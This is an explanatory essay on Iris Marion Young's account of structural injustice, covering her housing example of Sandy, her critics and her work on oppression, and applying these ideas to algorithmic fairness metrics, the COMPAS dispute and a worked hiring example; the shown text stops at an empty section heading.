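# Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice and its use in AI governance and technology workplaces

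## Young's work and the basic terms

Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) was an American political philosopher who wrote on justice, democracy and feminism. Born in New York, she received her doctorate from Pennsylvania State University in 1974, taught political theory at the University of Pittsburgh for nine years, and became a professor of political science at the University of Chicago in 2000. She also campaigned for women's human rights, debt relief for Africa and workers' rights, according to her obituary in the University of Chicago Chronicle, *Political theorist Young made her analyses relevant to contemporary world* (2006). Her later theory draws much of its material from the anti-sweatshop movement.

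Young's best-known example, from *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003), is Sandy, a single mother who needs a new home because a developer has bought her building and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works in a suburban mall, and the few apartments near it are very expensive. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive away. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, but she has spent her savings on the car she needs to get to work. Nobody has cheated Sandy or broken a law. The developer, agents, home buyers and planners have all done roughly what people in their place normally do, and together their actions may leave her homeless.

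Young's central claim is that Sandy suffers an injustice even though there is no culprit. Her trouble is not her own fault, nor is it bad luck, since anyone could predict that such a housing market will leave some people without a decent home. Young calls this a structural injustice, and she holds that everyone who takes part in the processes behind it shares a responsibility to change them, whether or not they deserve blame. A social structure, in this sense, is the set of rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings, created by past actions, that determines which options people have in different social positions, such as renter or landlord.

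### How the idea developed

Young brought these pieces together over more than a decade. *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the book that made her name, examines what injustice consists in and already treats oppression as something that ordinary, well-meaning people sustain by doing their jobs and following the rules. She later focused on who should act against it. *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) is mainly about democratic theory, but Young afterwards referred readers to its third chapter, along with two articles from 2001 and 2002, for her concept of structural processes.

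Her Lindley Lecture, given at the University of Kansas on 5 May 2003, joined that concept to an account of responsibility and included Sandy's story. In the same year she wrote about sweatshops for the magazine *Dissent*, and in December 2004 the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published her "Responsibility and Global Labor Justice". The clothing trade was a harder case than housing because a shopper in Chicago and a machinist in Manila don't live under one government, as Sandy and the people whose choices constrain her do. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, a shortened version of a longer paper, Young (2005) therefore bases responsibility on people's connection through shared social processes. The full paper, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), appeared in January of the year she died and uses the name by which most people now know the theory, the social connection model.

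Young died before her book on the subject, *Responsibility for Justice*, was published in 2011. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a critical review essay, describes the book as combining and extending her earlier papers. In it, Young returns to Sandy's case and argues against new opponents, writers on American welfare policy such as Charles Murray and Lawrence Mead, who explained poverty largely by the choices of the poor. Young accepts that Sandy's past choices helped put her in her situation, but denies that this settles whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position.

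The phrase "structural injustice" has since spread well beyond Young's readers, and its meaning has become less precise. Browne and McKeown (2024) introduce *What Is Structural Injustice?*, a collection of fourteen essays, by admitting to "a great deal of confusion" about the subject. Some contributors think structural injustice by nature has no traceable author, while others include cases in which powerful agents deliberately keep an injustice going.

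### Rawls and the basic structure

Young took the idea that justice is about structures from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later political philosophy in English. Rawls holds that the primary subject of justice is the "basic structure" of society, meaning the way its major institutions together assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. These institutions include the legal system, markets, the ownership of productive property and the family. They shape people's prospects from birth, before they have chosen anything. The result of an honest bargain between two people may still trouble us if these institutions had left one of them with almost nothing beforehand.

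Like Rawls, Young treats justice as first a question about how institutions work together. For her, individual conduct matters to justice because it helps make up the structure. But in the Lindley Lecture she complains that Rawls says little about what a structure is. She adds the basic positions in the division of labour to his list of institutions, and insists that structures exist "only in the action and interaction of persons". Rawls can assign the upkeep of just institutions mostly to laws and public bodies, and leave people free to pursue their own ends within the rules. If the structure instead consists of what people do every day, home buyers and shoppers are part of it, and a legislature cannot do all of that upkeep for them.

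Young also disagrees with Rawls about how to assess institutions. In *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously*, Young (2006) quotes his proposal for a standard by which to assess "the distributive aspects of the basic structure". She instead judges institutions by whether they reduce the threat of domination and support everyone's chances to develop and use their capacities.

Rawls and Young also differ over borders. Rawls assumes that people owe each other justice within a single, relatively closed society, and that they owe outsiders something less. Young argues that people who trade with and depend on one another owe each other fair terms even before they share political institutions, which are among the means of securing those terms. She also rejects the view that everyone owes the same to every human being, which she finds too demanding and contrary to moral intuition. She draws on the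 philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that we take on commitments to the people whose activity our own plans take for granted. On this argument, a retailer that plans its season around factories in the Philippines owes justice to the people who sew there.

### The distributive paradigm

The main argument of Young's 1990 book underlies the dispute over the yardstick. Young uses the term "distributive paradigm" for theories that treat justice as a question of how much each person in a society has and whether that distribution is fair. In *Five Faces of Citational Injustice*, which applies the book to how scholars cite one another, Popowich (2026) explains that this approach assumes people are already free and undominated, so the only question left is how to divide the products of a working economy. Young denies that anyone may assume this about liberal democracies.

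She has two objections, which apply to different versions of the view. The first is that, for material goods such as income, a focus on who has what hides the institutions that produced the pattern. One of her examples is a rural town in Massachusetts whose residents fought a plan to site a hazardous waste plant there. Their grievance was that state law gave them no power to refuse the plant, and no payment to the town would have fixed that. A defender of Rawls can reply that he also counts rights, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect among the things a society distributes. Young's second objection addresses this wider version. She argues that rights and power are relations between people, so it is misleading to speak of portions of them. A manager's power, unlike a bank balance, consists in other people's readiness to carry out the manager's instructions under rules that require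 them to.

The second objection is weaker than the first, because which employees should have a vote on the board is still a distributive question, and a sensible one. The objection does still hold as a point about remedies. A government can tax the gains from an unfair arrangement and redistribute them every year, but if the arrangement stays in place, it will keep producing the same gap. Young never says that distribution is unimportant, but she argues that people overlook decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture when they discuss only distribution.

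Young treats domination and oppression, rather than unfair shares, as the two basic forms of injustice. Domination means being subject to decisions or conditions that one has no part in determining. Oppression, as she uses the word, means institutional limits on people's ability to develop and exercise their capacities. The two often occur together, but the people of the Massachusetts town could be dominated in the decision about the waste plant without being an oppressed group.

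### Five forms of oppression

*Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of a chapter from the 1990 book, uses "oppression" as the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s did, to mean disadvantages that the normal life of a well-intentioned society imposes on some groups. For Young, members of a social group share a history and a way of life that form part of who they are, and others often identify them as members whether they like it or not. This makes a social group more than a set of people who share an attribute, such as eye colour, and different from a club that people join. An oppressed group need not have a deliberate oppressor, although in everyday speech the word suggests a tyrant. But some other group is always better off by comparison and has an interest in things staying as they are.

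Young thinks that no single definition of oppression fits women, Black Americans, old people, disabled people and the working class alike, and that attempts to find one led to fruitless quarrels over whose oppression was worst. She therefore describes five forms of oppression and counts a group as oppressed if it suffers any of them. Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) points out that many groups suffer several.

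Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's work to benefit another group. The idea comes from Marx's account of wage labour, and Young extends it to gender and race. She writes that in much of the world's farming, men take to market what women have produced, and usually receive the status and often all of the income.

Marginalisation happens to people whom the system of labour cannot or will not use. Young considers it perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because it can lead to severe deprivation and even extermination. Money alone does not end it, since a retired person with a comfortable pension may still have no recognised role in activities that others consider useful.

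Powerlessness is the condition of those who take orders and rarely have the right to give them. Young is describing the gap between professionals and other workers. Most professionals have a boss too, but they have some say over their working day, a career that develops, and the respect of strangers. A call-centre worker who reads from someone else's script and must ask permission to depart from it has little of this.

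Young uses the term "cultural imperialism" to describe how a dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone. Other groups then seem to deviate from that norm, and people stereotype them while overlooking their point of view. An official form with one box for "husband" and one for "wife" is a small example of this for a couple of two women.

Violence counts as a form of oppression when members of a group live with the knowledge that someone may attack or humiliate them merely for belonging to it. Young gives the example of a gay man whom strangers harass in the street. She acknowledges that violence fits a little awkwardly with the other forms of oppression, since it has clear culprits. The structural part is the background that makes such attacks likely and lets others tolerate them, and it affects even gay men who have never been attacked.

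Young believed that the five forms together cover all the groups that these movements called oppressed. Her claim was about the United States in the late twentieth century, so it is an open question whether the list is complete for other places or for kinds of work that did not exist then.

### How AI systems are built

Young did not write about artificial intelligence. Most of the systems to which later authors have applied her ideas use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for a decision from examples instead of developers writing them out. A landlord might, for example, use a tenant-screening product to assess Sandy. The product's data are records of past tenants' incomes, debts, earlier addresses and how each tenancy went. Its target is what the developer wants to predict, such as whether the landlord filed for eviction within two years. The model is a mathematical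 function *f* with many adjustable numbers. In training, the computer changes those numbers so that, on average over all the records, *f*(*x*), the output for a past tenant with record *x*, is as close as possible to *y*, the actual outcome of that tenancy. The landlord can then enter a new applicant's record and get a score.

People make choices at each step, and the choice of target is easy to overlook. A landlord wants to know who will be a reliable tenant, but the records show only who faced an eviction filing, which also depends on how quickly landlords in each district go to court. The filings are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about.

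A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also has data, a target and a model. The data are very large amounts of text, and the target is the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train the model further, using tasks whose results a computer can check and people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions reliably enough to be useful. Its output is text or, once someone connects it to other software, actions such as editing a file or sending a message. It differs from a scoring system mainly in having no particular decision built into it. The screening product gives one number per applicant, and an auditor can compare those numbers across groups. The same language model might help a tenant write a complaint and summarise rental applications for an agent, and it scores people only if someone asks it to.

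It is hard to say who first applied Young's ideas to such systems. Popowich mentions a 2021 paper by Kumar and Karusala that used her work in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, but it was about citation, not AI. The link was explicit by 2022, when the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that mathematical tests of fairness rest on the distributive view of justice and leave out the injustices that Young described. That same year, Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen made a related argument about bias in medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*.

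## What makes an injustice structural

Young explained structural injustice, the concept since applied to AI, mainly through Sandy's search for a home, and much of her argument depends on its details. In the 2003 lecture, Sandy has two children and works as a sales clerk. She spends more than three hours a day on buses and her old building is falling apart, so at first she sees the move as a chance to find somewhere better. An agent at an apartment-finding service listens to what she needs and goes out of his way to arrange viewings. But most of the suburban apartments she could afford are on the far side of the city from the mall where she works, so she has to spend some of her rent money on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. In the apartment she settles for, the children would share the bedroom and she would sleep on a fold-out bed in the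 living room. The landlord then asks for the usual deposit, but she can't pay it.

Young tells the story so that Sandy's trouble doesn't depend on anyone's wrongdoing. Sandy is white, which rules out the most familiar kind of housing discrimination, and the agent does more than his job requires. In the 2011 retelling, Young considers the people most likely to be blamed (the owner, the landlord and the broker) and argues that none of them need have done anything wrong. Estlund (2020), in *What’s Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, calls this the "innocence exercise" and grants that it has force, although he thinks Young stops it too soon. In the 2003 version, the only person at fault is Sandy's old landlord, who let the building decay. Young says later in the lecture that landlords who do this deserve blame. But even if he had maintained the building well, the developer could still have bought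 it and left Sandy looking for another home.

### Three ways to lose a home

Young's concept depends on distinguishing structural injustice from other ways Sandy could have lost her home. A landlord might turn her away because he dislikes single mothers, or a bank might practise redlining, refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. In such cases someone has wronged someone else, and Young wants the wrongdoers blamed and punished.

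In the 2011 book, Young also treats harm from the policies of states or other powerful institutions as a separate kind of wrong. Suppose a city council orders the demolition of Sandy's building and others like it to drive out poor tenants. No landlord has to be prejudiced for this to happen, but the council's critics can name the policy and the officials behind it.

Young writes in her 2011 book that the wrong done to Sandy is "attributable neither to individual fault nor to specifically unjust policy". When one of these is the cause, removing it helps her. Without the prejudiced landlord, Sandy would get the apartment, and without the council's order, she would keep the home she had. But if the developer in Sandy's story had never gone into business, another would probably have bought the building, and even if nobody had, other renters in her city would still face the same trouble.

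It is harder to distinguish a structural injustice from one caused by policy. Most of the homes near the mall where Sandy works are single-family houses, and in many American suburbs zoning law permits little else. The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou, in Browne and McKeown's collection, disputes Young's finding that the state is not at fault. She compares Sandy with Marcell, a real person who tried to work hard, leave welfare and get a university education but was kept in poverty by state bureaucracy. Mantouvalou traces such cases to particular legal rules that look legitimate but leave workers open to exploitation. Young can accept that these rules exist, since she lists land-use regulators among the people who contribute to Sandy's trouble, but she has to deny that any one rule accounts for it. A new zoning code would help Sandy, but she would still have a low wage, need money for a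 deposit and face a two-year wait for a subsidy. Whether some powerful agent could have prevented the whole outcome is a separate dispute.

### What a structure consists of

If no person or single policy explains Sandy's trouble, Young needs another explanation. Hers is structure, a concept she builds from three earlier theorists, using each to correct a weakness in the previous one's account.

Young takes from the sociologist Peter Blau the idea that a structure is a space of social positions among which a population is distributed. Each position exists only in relation to others, as a tenant needs a landlord. Sandy is a renter, a low-paid employee and a single parent, and the combination of these positions traps her. A second wage might cover the deposit, and a woman without children could take a room in a shared flat. Young notes that the owner of an apartment complex and the head of a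 zoning board face constraints too, but they have far more options. Positions also outlast the people in them. If Sandy gets a promotion, the mall will hire another clerk who earns the same wage and also needs housing.

Young warns that a map of positions can make structure look like a building that people walk around in. She turns to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who defines structures as rules and resources that people draw on when they act and reproduce by acting, as speakers keep a language alive by speaking it. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly for her job and partly because people around her think suburbs are more comfortable than city centres. When families act on that belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. This makes the belief truer, and the demand for suburban homes, to which Sandy adds a little,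 helps price her out.

Much of what limits Sandy is physical infrastructure, which the phrase "rules and resources" describes poorly because it suggests things that people choose to use. Young therefore takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the term "practico-inert" for what past actions have left behind in the world. For example, planners' past decisions about highways and rail lines now determine how long it takes to get from a cheap apartment to the mall. Sartre uses another term, "counter-finality", for a collective result that nobody intended and that may defeat the purposes of those who produced it. Traffic is one such result, because everyone drives to save time and the roads fill up. Sandy's new apartment is forty-five minutes from work except when traffic is heavy, and her car will add to that traffic. On a larger scale, young professionals move back to the city centre, investors see the demand,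 developers convert old buildings into condominiums, and poorer tenants have to leave, though presumably none of the newcomers wanted that.

Collins reports in *Rage Against the Machine* that Young's 2011 book describes four aspects of structure. People experience it as an objective fact that constrains and enables them; it is a large-scale space of positions; it exists only in actions; and it commonly involves results that nobody intended. The first and third aspects are compatible. For example, a person acting alone experiences the housing market as fixed, even though it would change if enough people acted differently.

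Others reject parts of this account. McKeown, in the collection she edited with Browne, objects that merging structure and action so closely makes power hard to analyse, and she treats the two as separate but affecting each other. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, criticises current debates for treating structures mainly as constraints, which makes change seem possible only from outside them. Sandy's story encourages this view because almost everything in it blocks her, but rules also enable people to act. The lease that requires a deposit from Sandy would also, once she signed it, stop the landlord from evicting her at will.

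### The 2011 definition

Young gives her fullest definition in the same book. An injustice is structural when social processes put large groups of people under a "systematic threat" of being dominated or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes must also enable others to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own abilities.

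Young uses "social processes" to mean the structure itself. Collins points out that she chose the word "processes" only to stress that structures are always in motion. The phrase "large groups" excludes a single person's odd misfortune. Young says that hundreds of thousands of Americans have stories like Sandy's, with small variations. Members of such a group only have to occupy a similar position. They do not need the common history or way of life that the social groups in her 1990 book require.

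A "systematic threat" is one that comes from the way things normally work. The threat is enough to make an injustice, even if the harm never happens. Jonathan Wolff, whose chapter opens Browne and McKeown's collection, welcomes this. A clerk on Sandy's wage who happens to have an aunt with a spare room will not become homeless, but she has lived under the same threat and suffers the same injustice. Deprivation also means more than a low income. Sandy has a steady job, but she stands to lose the time, space and security that she and her children need to study, rest or learn a trade.

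The requirement that others gain is more open to dispute. Estlund condenses the definition to domination or deprivation combined with inequality, so a process that harmed everybody equally would not satisfy it. Wolff doubts that every loss needs a matching gain. He imagines families who move to an area for its good bus service, which then ends at short notice, leaving them unable to get to work or school. They may have a complaint of justice even if nobody profits from the cut. He therefore prefers to read Young's definition as one sufficient condition for structural injustice, not a necessary one. The dispute makes little difference to Sandy's case, because condominium buyers do gain from the market that excludes her.

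Wolff also distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice. Millions of shoppers who move online may put many shops out of business without treating the shopkeepers unjustly. To call Sandy's trouble an injustice, Young needs a reason beyond the fact that a structure harmed her.

### The argument from Sandy's case

She gives her reasons in a few paragraphs of the 2003 lecture. They amount to this argument:

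1. The normal operation of markets and institutions causes Sandy's trouble. Anyone could predict it, and other arrangements would avoid it.
2. The trouble is not Sandy's own fault.
3. It is not bad luck, like a lightning strike.
4. So Sandy suffers an injustice, although nobody need have acted wrongly.

Young concedes in the lecture that some people will contest this, and says she will assume it from there on. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman complained that she never argues for treating Sandy's situation as an injustice, and Estlund agrees with him. The conclusion does need a further premise, and Young seems to rely on the idea that a society treats people unjustly when its ordinary workings cause them a serious deprivation that they did not bring on themselves and that the society could have avoided.

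### Whether structures explain anything

Young bases her prediction on the general claim that cities with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale investment in non-profit housing will have too few decent homes that poorer people can afford. She mentions European countries with more active housing policies to show that things could be different, though she admits that people like Sandy live in many rich countries. Her evidence suggests that governments can make such cases rarer but not that they can prevent them all, and the weaker claim is enough for her argument.

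Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, argues in *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016) that social structures can explain what individual actions alone cannot. Her influential argument answers the sceptic who says that only people act, and that once we know what the developer, the home buyers and the planners did, the word "structure" adds nothing. She uses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that the class will get exactly one A, and Mary gets it. Writing an original and thoughtful exam does not fully explain her A, because several students might have done so and still only one could have had it. Mary got it because her exam was the best, which matters so much only because of the teacher's rule. Her work explains why she got the A rather than a classmate, but we need the rule to explain why her classmates had to get lower grades, however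 well they wrote.

Housing works in a similar way. Suppose that a hundred households in Sandy's city need a cheap apartment and only ninety exist. Facts about each household, such as its savings, its size and how early it began to look, explain which ten go without, but not why ten households do. If a charity taught all hundred to save, Sandy might be able to afford the deposit, but ten households would still go without one of these apartments.

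The sceptic can answer that the number of apartments also results from individual decisions by builders, lenders and voters. Young would agree, since she thinks structures exist only in what people do. Her claim is about which facts explain the shortage. If other people with ordinary motives replaced every builder and lender, the shortage would remain, because the replacements would face the same prices, rules and roads. *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales* (Sankaran, 2021) supports this with historical examples in which people's motives stay the same but different institutions lead to morally different outcomes.

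In Browne and McKeown's collection, Haslanger also offers three reasons why people keep such arrangements going: people understand one another more easily when they follow established practices, those practices give some people the power to maintain them, and material conditions are hard to change. Haslanger (2024) argues in *Social Structures as a Site for Injustice* that philosophers need social theory of this kind because a picture of society common among them, which she calls "associationist", fails to capture structural injustice.

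### Sandy's own choices

Murray, in *Losing Ground* (1984), and Mead, in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), argued that American welfare programmes had failed, and they wanted the poor to take responsibility for supporting themselves. Such ideas lay behind the welfare law that Bill Clinton signed in 1996, which ended the entitlement to welfare, limited how long people could receive it and generally required recipients to work. Someone who shares this outlook might say that Sandy should have learned a trade before she had children.

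In the 2003 lecture Young defends Sandy's character, describing her as a dutiful employee who helps her children with their homework and takes them to the doctor. This defence is risky because it suggests that a lazier tenant in the same market would have no complaint. By 2011 Young no longer relied on it. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* recounts that she came to call facts about Sandy as an individual "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". In the example of the hundred households, Sandy's choices may explain why she is one of the ten, but not why there are ten. Young's argument therefore rests on the more modest claim that the tenants' failings do not account for the shortage, which can be true even if Sandy is not blameless.

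As Godoy (2013) explains in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, Young also attributes three assumptions to Murray and Mead. They suppose that poverty results from either structures or personal choices, but never both. They ignore the background conditions against which poor people choose. And they look only at the irresponsibility of the poor, as if everyone else met their obligations. In a review of Young's book *Responsibility for Justice*, Risse (2011) argues that she is so plainly right to reject all three that Murray and Mead could agree with her. Risse thinks the dispute is mostly about facts, such as how welfare affects people's decisions to work or have children, and which programmes get people out of poverty.

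Risse's point applies to housing too, because the number of cheap apartments is not fixed. If enough people in Sandy's position earned more, builders would have a reason to build for them, so the choices of many individuals would change how many households go without housing. Murray argued that welfare rules had made short-sighted choices attractive to many people. That explanation also relies on rules and positions, so Young could accept its form while disputing the evidence. Her disagreement with Murray is then largely about which structures cause the harm, and philosophy alone can't settle that.

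### Sandy's luck

Luck egalitarians such as Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen explain differently why others owe Sandy something. They think people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck, and that society should compensate those who are badly off through no fault of their own. Young says in a note to the 2003 lecture that she draws on some of their reasons. But they count whatever people did not choose as luck, which puts a housing shortage in the same category as a lightning strike. Young thinks it is very important to distinguish the two, though she says in the note that she has no space to defend doing so.

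In the 2011 book, Young argues that Dworkin overlooks how a society turns a trait into a disadvantage. Poor eyesight stops someone from becoming a good civil engineer, she writes, only where schools and employers fail to accommodate it. Compensating such a person would leave the schools and employers unchanged. Risse thinks she is unfair to Dworkin, who includes social background among the circumstances people need protection from. He reads Dworkin as justifying strong, continuing redistribution to prevent a divided society, not just payments to people already in trouble.

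If Risse is right, a luck egalitarian could support the same housing programme as Young but, unlike her, would have to work out how far Sandy chose her situation before deciding what others owe her. White (2016), in *Justice and Solidarity*, doubts that anyone can determine people's responsibility for outcomes without first having a theory of justice. Sandy chose to have children, for example, but whether that choice could leave her without a home depends on the housing market. In a city with plenty of cheap apartments, she would lose only some money and sleep. Nobody can say which of these consequences she ought to bear without first knowing which housing arrangements are fair.

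The premise that Sandy's plight is not bad luck also needs a small qualification. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, adapts her story to a woman called Jane and adds a natural disaster. If an earthquake destroys a tenant's building, that is bad luck. But if she can't find another home because the city already had too few, the earthquake explains only why she lost the first one. Young herself argued that much of the devastation from Hurricane Katrina had social causes. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about Sandy's vulnerability, whatever event exposes it.

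### Injustice without wrongdoing

Even if Young is right on all these points, Estlund's "culprit problem" remains: how can something be wrong if nobody did wrong? The answer matters to Sandy because resentment and indignation are fitting responses to a wrong, whereas someone who resents the stone she stubbed her toe on is making a mistake. If Sandy's situation is merely bad, she has no grievance, though others may have good reason to help her.

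Estlund first suggests that there may be culprits after all. People can be at fault for what they failed to do, for carelessness, and for things they did long ago. A builder who ignores the building code wrongs the people his house falls on decades later, even if he is dead by then. Young examines the owner, the landlord and the broker, but says little about earlier lawmakers and lobbyists, or about voters who never took an interest in housing.

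Young might reply that people wrong Sandy by leaving the housing market as it is once they know its effects. Estlund thinks this wrong comes too late to explain why the situation is unjust. If people have a duty to correct the situation because it is unjust, it must be unjust before anyone fails in that duty.

Estlund also has an argument that does not assume every wrong needs a culprit. In his imaginary town of Plainville, a hurricane leaves the police unable to work, and for several years the strong can rob the weak without fear of punishment. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's influential account of domination, the strong now dominate the weak, even if they never rob anyone. But nobody has a grievance against a hurricane, and Estlund concludes that no social pattern can justify a grievance by itself, because a natural event could in principle have produced the same pattern. If Sandy has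 a grievance, it must depend on how her situation came about. Estlund then asks what a social cause adds when nobody involved did wrong.

Young's definition mentions social processes, so an inequality caused purely by a hurricane would not count as structural injustice, but this leaves open Estlund's question about what a social cause adds. Collins answers that Estlund treats a structure as a state of affairs that could have various causes, whereas for Young the processes are the structure. On Collins's account, people in their roles make up a structure as parts make up a machine, so the target of anger can differ from its audience. Sandy can be angry at the housing market while addressing the landlords, buyers and voters whose conduct keeps it going. Her anger can then serve some of the purposes of blame, such as protesting and sharpening people's sense of what is wrong, without accusing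 any of them personally. Collins compares this to a political leader who apologises for something the state did centuries ago, but nobody can answer for a hurricane in that way.

Collins argues convincingly that anger at a structure can serve a purpose. She is less convincing on whether the anger is justified, because a protest can focus attention on a problem even when nobody has been wronged. Estlund (2025), in *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, goes further and offers an explanation of why such situations seem wrong to us. On his account, they closely resemble the results of wrongdoing, with some people gaining at others' expense, so we sense a wrongdoer even when there is none, much as someone can feel in danger on a ledge they know to be safe.

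Others face this difficulty too. Estlund points out that Rawls also calls unjust institutions a wrong, while holding that fair dealings between individuals can add up to an unfair background. In *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) finds a similar gap in McKeown's account, which he thinks explains the "structural" part better than the "injustice". Elizabeth Anderson takes the opposite view to Young's, that the world is just once everyone has done all that justice requires of them.

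But if Sandy's grievance has to rest on someone's past wrongdoing, it may depend on why a city council voted as it did in 1960. She would have a grievance if the council was bribed but not if it made an honest mistake, even though her wage, her commute and the city's options for helping her would be the same in both cases.

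## Structural injustice compared with fairness to individuals

People who think every grievance comes from someone's wrongdoing tend to look for injustice in particular decisions. On this view, Sandy can't complain about a landlord who asks all applicants for three months' rent, because he has treated her like everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the principle that like cases deserve like treatment to Plato and Aristotle. In its individualistic form, the principle also requires judging each decision by itself. The landlord is therefore responsible for how he compares the applicants, but not for how they came to have such different savings.

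In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) describes this as the idea of a fair contest, in which the judges hold everyone to one standard and consider only what each person is like at the moment of decision. The idea suits software well because that moment is easy to isolate, as when a tenant-screening product takes in a record and produces a score. Computer scientists have turned the principle into fairness metrics, mathematical conditions that an auditor can test on a system's outputs.

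### The main fairness metrics

Suppose a system selects people for something they want, such as a loan. Let *D* = 1 if it selects a person, *Y* = 1 if the person has the quality that the lender is looking for (here, that they would repay), and *A* be the person's group. *P*(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is then the share of group *a* that the system selects. The best-known metrics are these:

- Individual fairness: |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′) for any two people *x* and *x*′. Here *p* is a person's probability of selection, and *d* measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the task.
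- Demographic parity: *P*(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*). The system selects the same share of each group.
- Equal true-positive rates: *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *b*). Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.
- Equal false-positive rates: *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = *b*). The same holds among people who would not repay.
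- Calibration: *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *b*) = *s* for every score *s*. If the system gives people a score of 0.7, then 70% of them repay, whichever group they belong to.

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, is the most direct translation of "treat like cases alike". It leaves the hard part, deciding which people are alike, to whoever supplies *d*. The other metrics compare groups, but they are still individualistic in the sense used here, because they test one decision procedure at a time and take the applicants as given. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that researchers often proposed such metrics with only a loose link to moral philosophy, which makes it hard to know which one to use when they conflict.

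### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous disagreement, in 2016, was about COMPAS, a product that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges see its scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Green recounts that ProPublica journalists studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, which made COMPAS, and several academics replied that a "high risk" label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. Both sides were right about the metric they wanted to apply, which was equal false-positive rates for ProPublica and calibration for Northpointe.

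An invented example with small numbers shows why a system usually can't satisfy both. Take two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 and 20 people respectively will reoffend. Suppose that the system labels 80% of future reoffenders in each group as high risk, which makes 40 and 16 people, and that 80% of its high-risk labels are correct in each group. It must then have labelled 50 people in one group and 20 in the other, so 10 and 4 of the labels are wrong. But these mistakes fall on 50 people who won't reoffend in one group and on 80 in the other, and the false-positive rates come to 20% and 5%. The general relation is

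false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × true-positive rate,

where *b* is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend) and *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. If *v* and the true-positive rate are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false-positive rates have to differ too, unless the system never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Green notes that equal error rates and calibration are compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and that both cases are exceedingly rare.

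Adjusting the system doesn't change the base rate *b*, which depends on how the two groups of defendants live and how the police treat them. A test of the decision alone leaves out these conditions.

### A hiring example

Metrics can miss something important even when they don't conflict. Imagine a company that receives applications for programming jobs from 800 men and 200 women. It requires five unbroken years of experience. Its system randomly selects half of the applicants who meet this requirement and rejects everyone else.

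| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Meet the rule | 400 | 60 |
| Selected | 200 | 30 |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 25% | 15% |

If "qualified" means meeting the rule, the error rates are equal. Individual fairness also holds, because any two people who meet the rule have the same chance of being selected. Each application shows whether the person meets the rule, so the system has nothing to predict and the conflict over COMPAS doesn't arise. Yet the company selects men at a much higher rate than women, and only 13% of its new programmers are women.

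The company could enforce demographic parity by selecting men and women at the same rate. To fill the same 230 jobs, it would select 23% of each group, or 184 men and 46 women. Women would then be 20% of the people hired, the same as their share of the applicants. Parity can't raise that figure further because it changes neither the rule nor the applicant pool. It would also create a new inequality, since among applicants who meet the rule, 77% of the women would get a job but only 46% of the men. The women whom the rule excludes would gain nothing, because all 46 women hired would have unbroken careers.

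The experience rule and the makeup of the applicant pool are separate obstacles for women. Suppose the company counts total years of experience instead of unbroken years, and 40 more women but no more men qualify. Half of the men and half of the women now meet the requirement. If the company hires half of the qualified applicants from each group, it hires 200 men and 50 women, with equal selection and error rates. Women are still only 20% of those hired because 800 of the 1,000 applicants are men.

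The company may have adopted its rule without thinking about women. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the third chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young draws on the political theorist Susan Okin to explain how such a rule can affect them. Good jobs are designed for workers who are available at least forty hours a week all year, while families rely mainly on women for unpaid care. Women therefore interrupt their paid work more often and earn less. The lower pay gives a couple a reason to protect the man's job the next time someone has to stay at home. An auditor who starts with the 1,000 applications sees the gaps in the women's records but not what caused them.

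### Mandy's loan

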